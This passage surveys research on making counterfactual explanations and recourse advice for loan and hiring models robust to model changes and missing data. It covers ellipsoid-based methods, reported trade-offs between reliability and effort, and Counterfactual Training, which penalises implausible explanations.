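Banks replace their models, and several models can be about equally accurate while disagreeing about individuals. In the loan example, a new model might not use the number of pets, and the applicant who bought three would be refused again. *ElliCE* (2026) looks for advice that would work under every nearly optimal model. It approximates this set of models by an ellipsoid, for which a formula gives the least favourable prediction, and finds the smallest change that still succeeds. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025) considers a single model that may change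 by a limited amount.

Agreement between models is some evidence that advice is sound, but it does not prove that a person who follows the advice has improved. If every accurate model uses the number of commits as a sign of skill, all of them will accept an applicant who pads a GitHub profile.

Missing entries in a record can make advice fail too. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) compared methods on records with one missing value. Advice from robust methods worked in a median of 86% of cases, versus 71% for other methods. Robust methods whose advice worked more often also tended to require larger changes. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (2026) likewise treats the reliability of advice and the effort of following it as a trade-off.

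*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve the model instead of the advice. During training, the method repeatedly searches for counterfactual explanations. It compares the finished ones with real members of the desired class, such as people who repaid their loans, and penalises the model if they look different. It treats unfinished ones from partway through the search as adversarial examples and trains the model to classify them correctly. The user can also mark features that people can't change, such as age, and the model learns to depend on them less.

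In experiments, this method made explanations up to 90% less implausible, and the changes they recommended were 19% smaller on average when some features were off limits. The models also became more robust to adversarial examples. Using unfinished explanations still requires something like truth proximity, because someone has to decide the right label for a record halfway between a refused applicant and an accepted one. A plausible record resembles those of people who repaid, but an applicant may achieve that resemblance without becoming any more able to repay.
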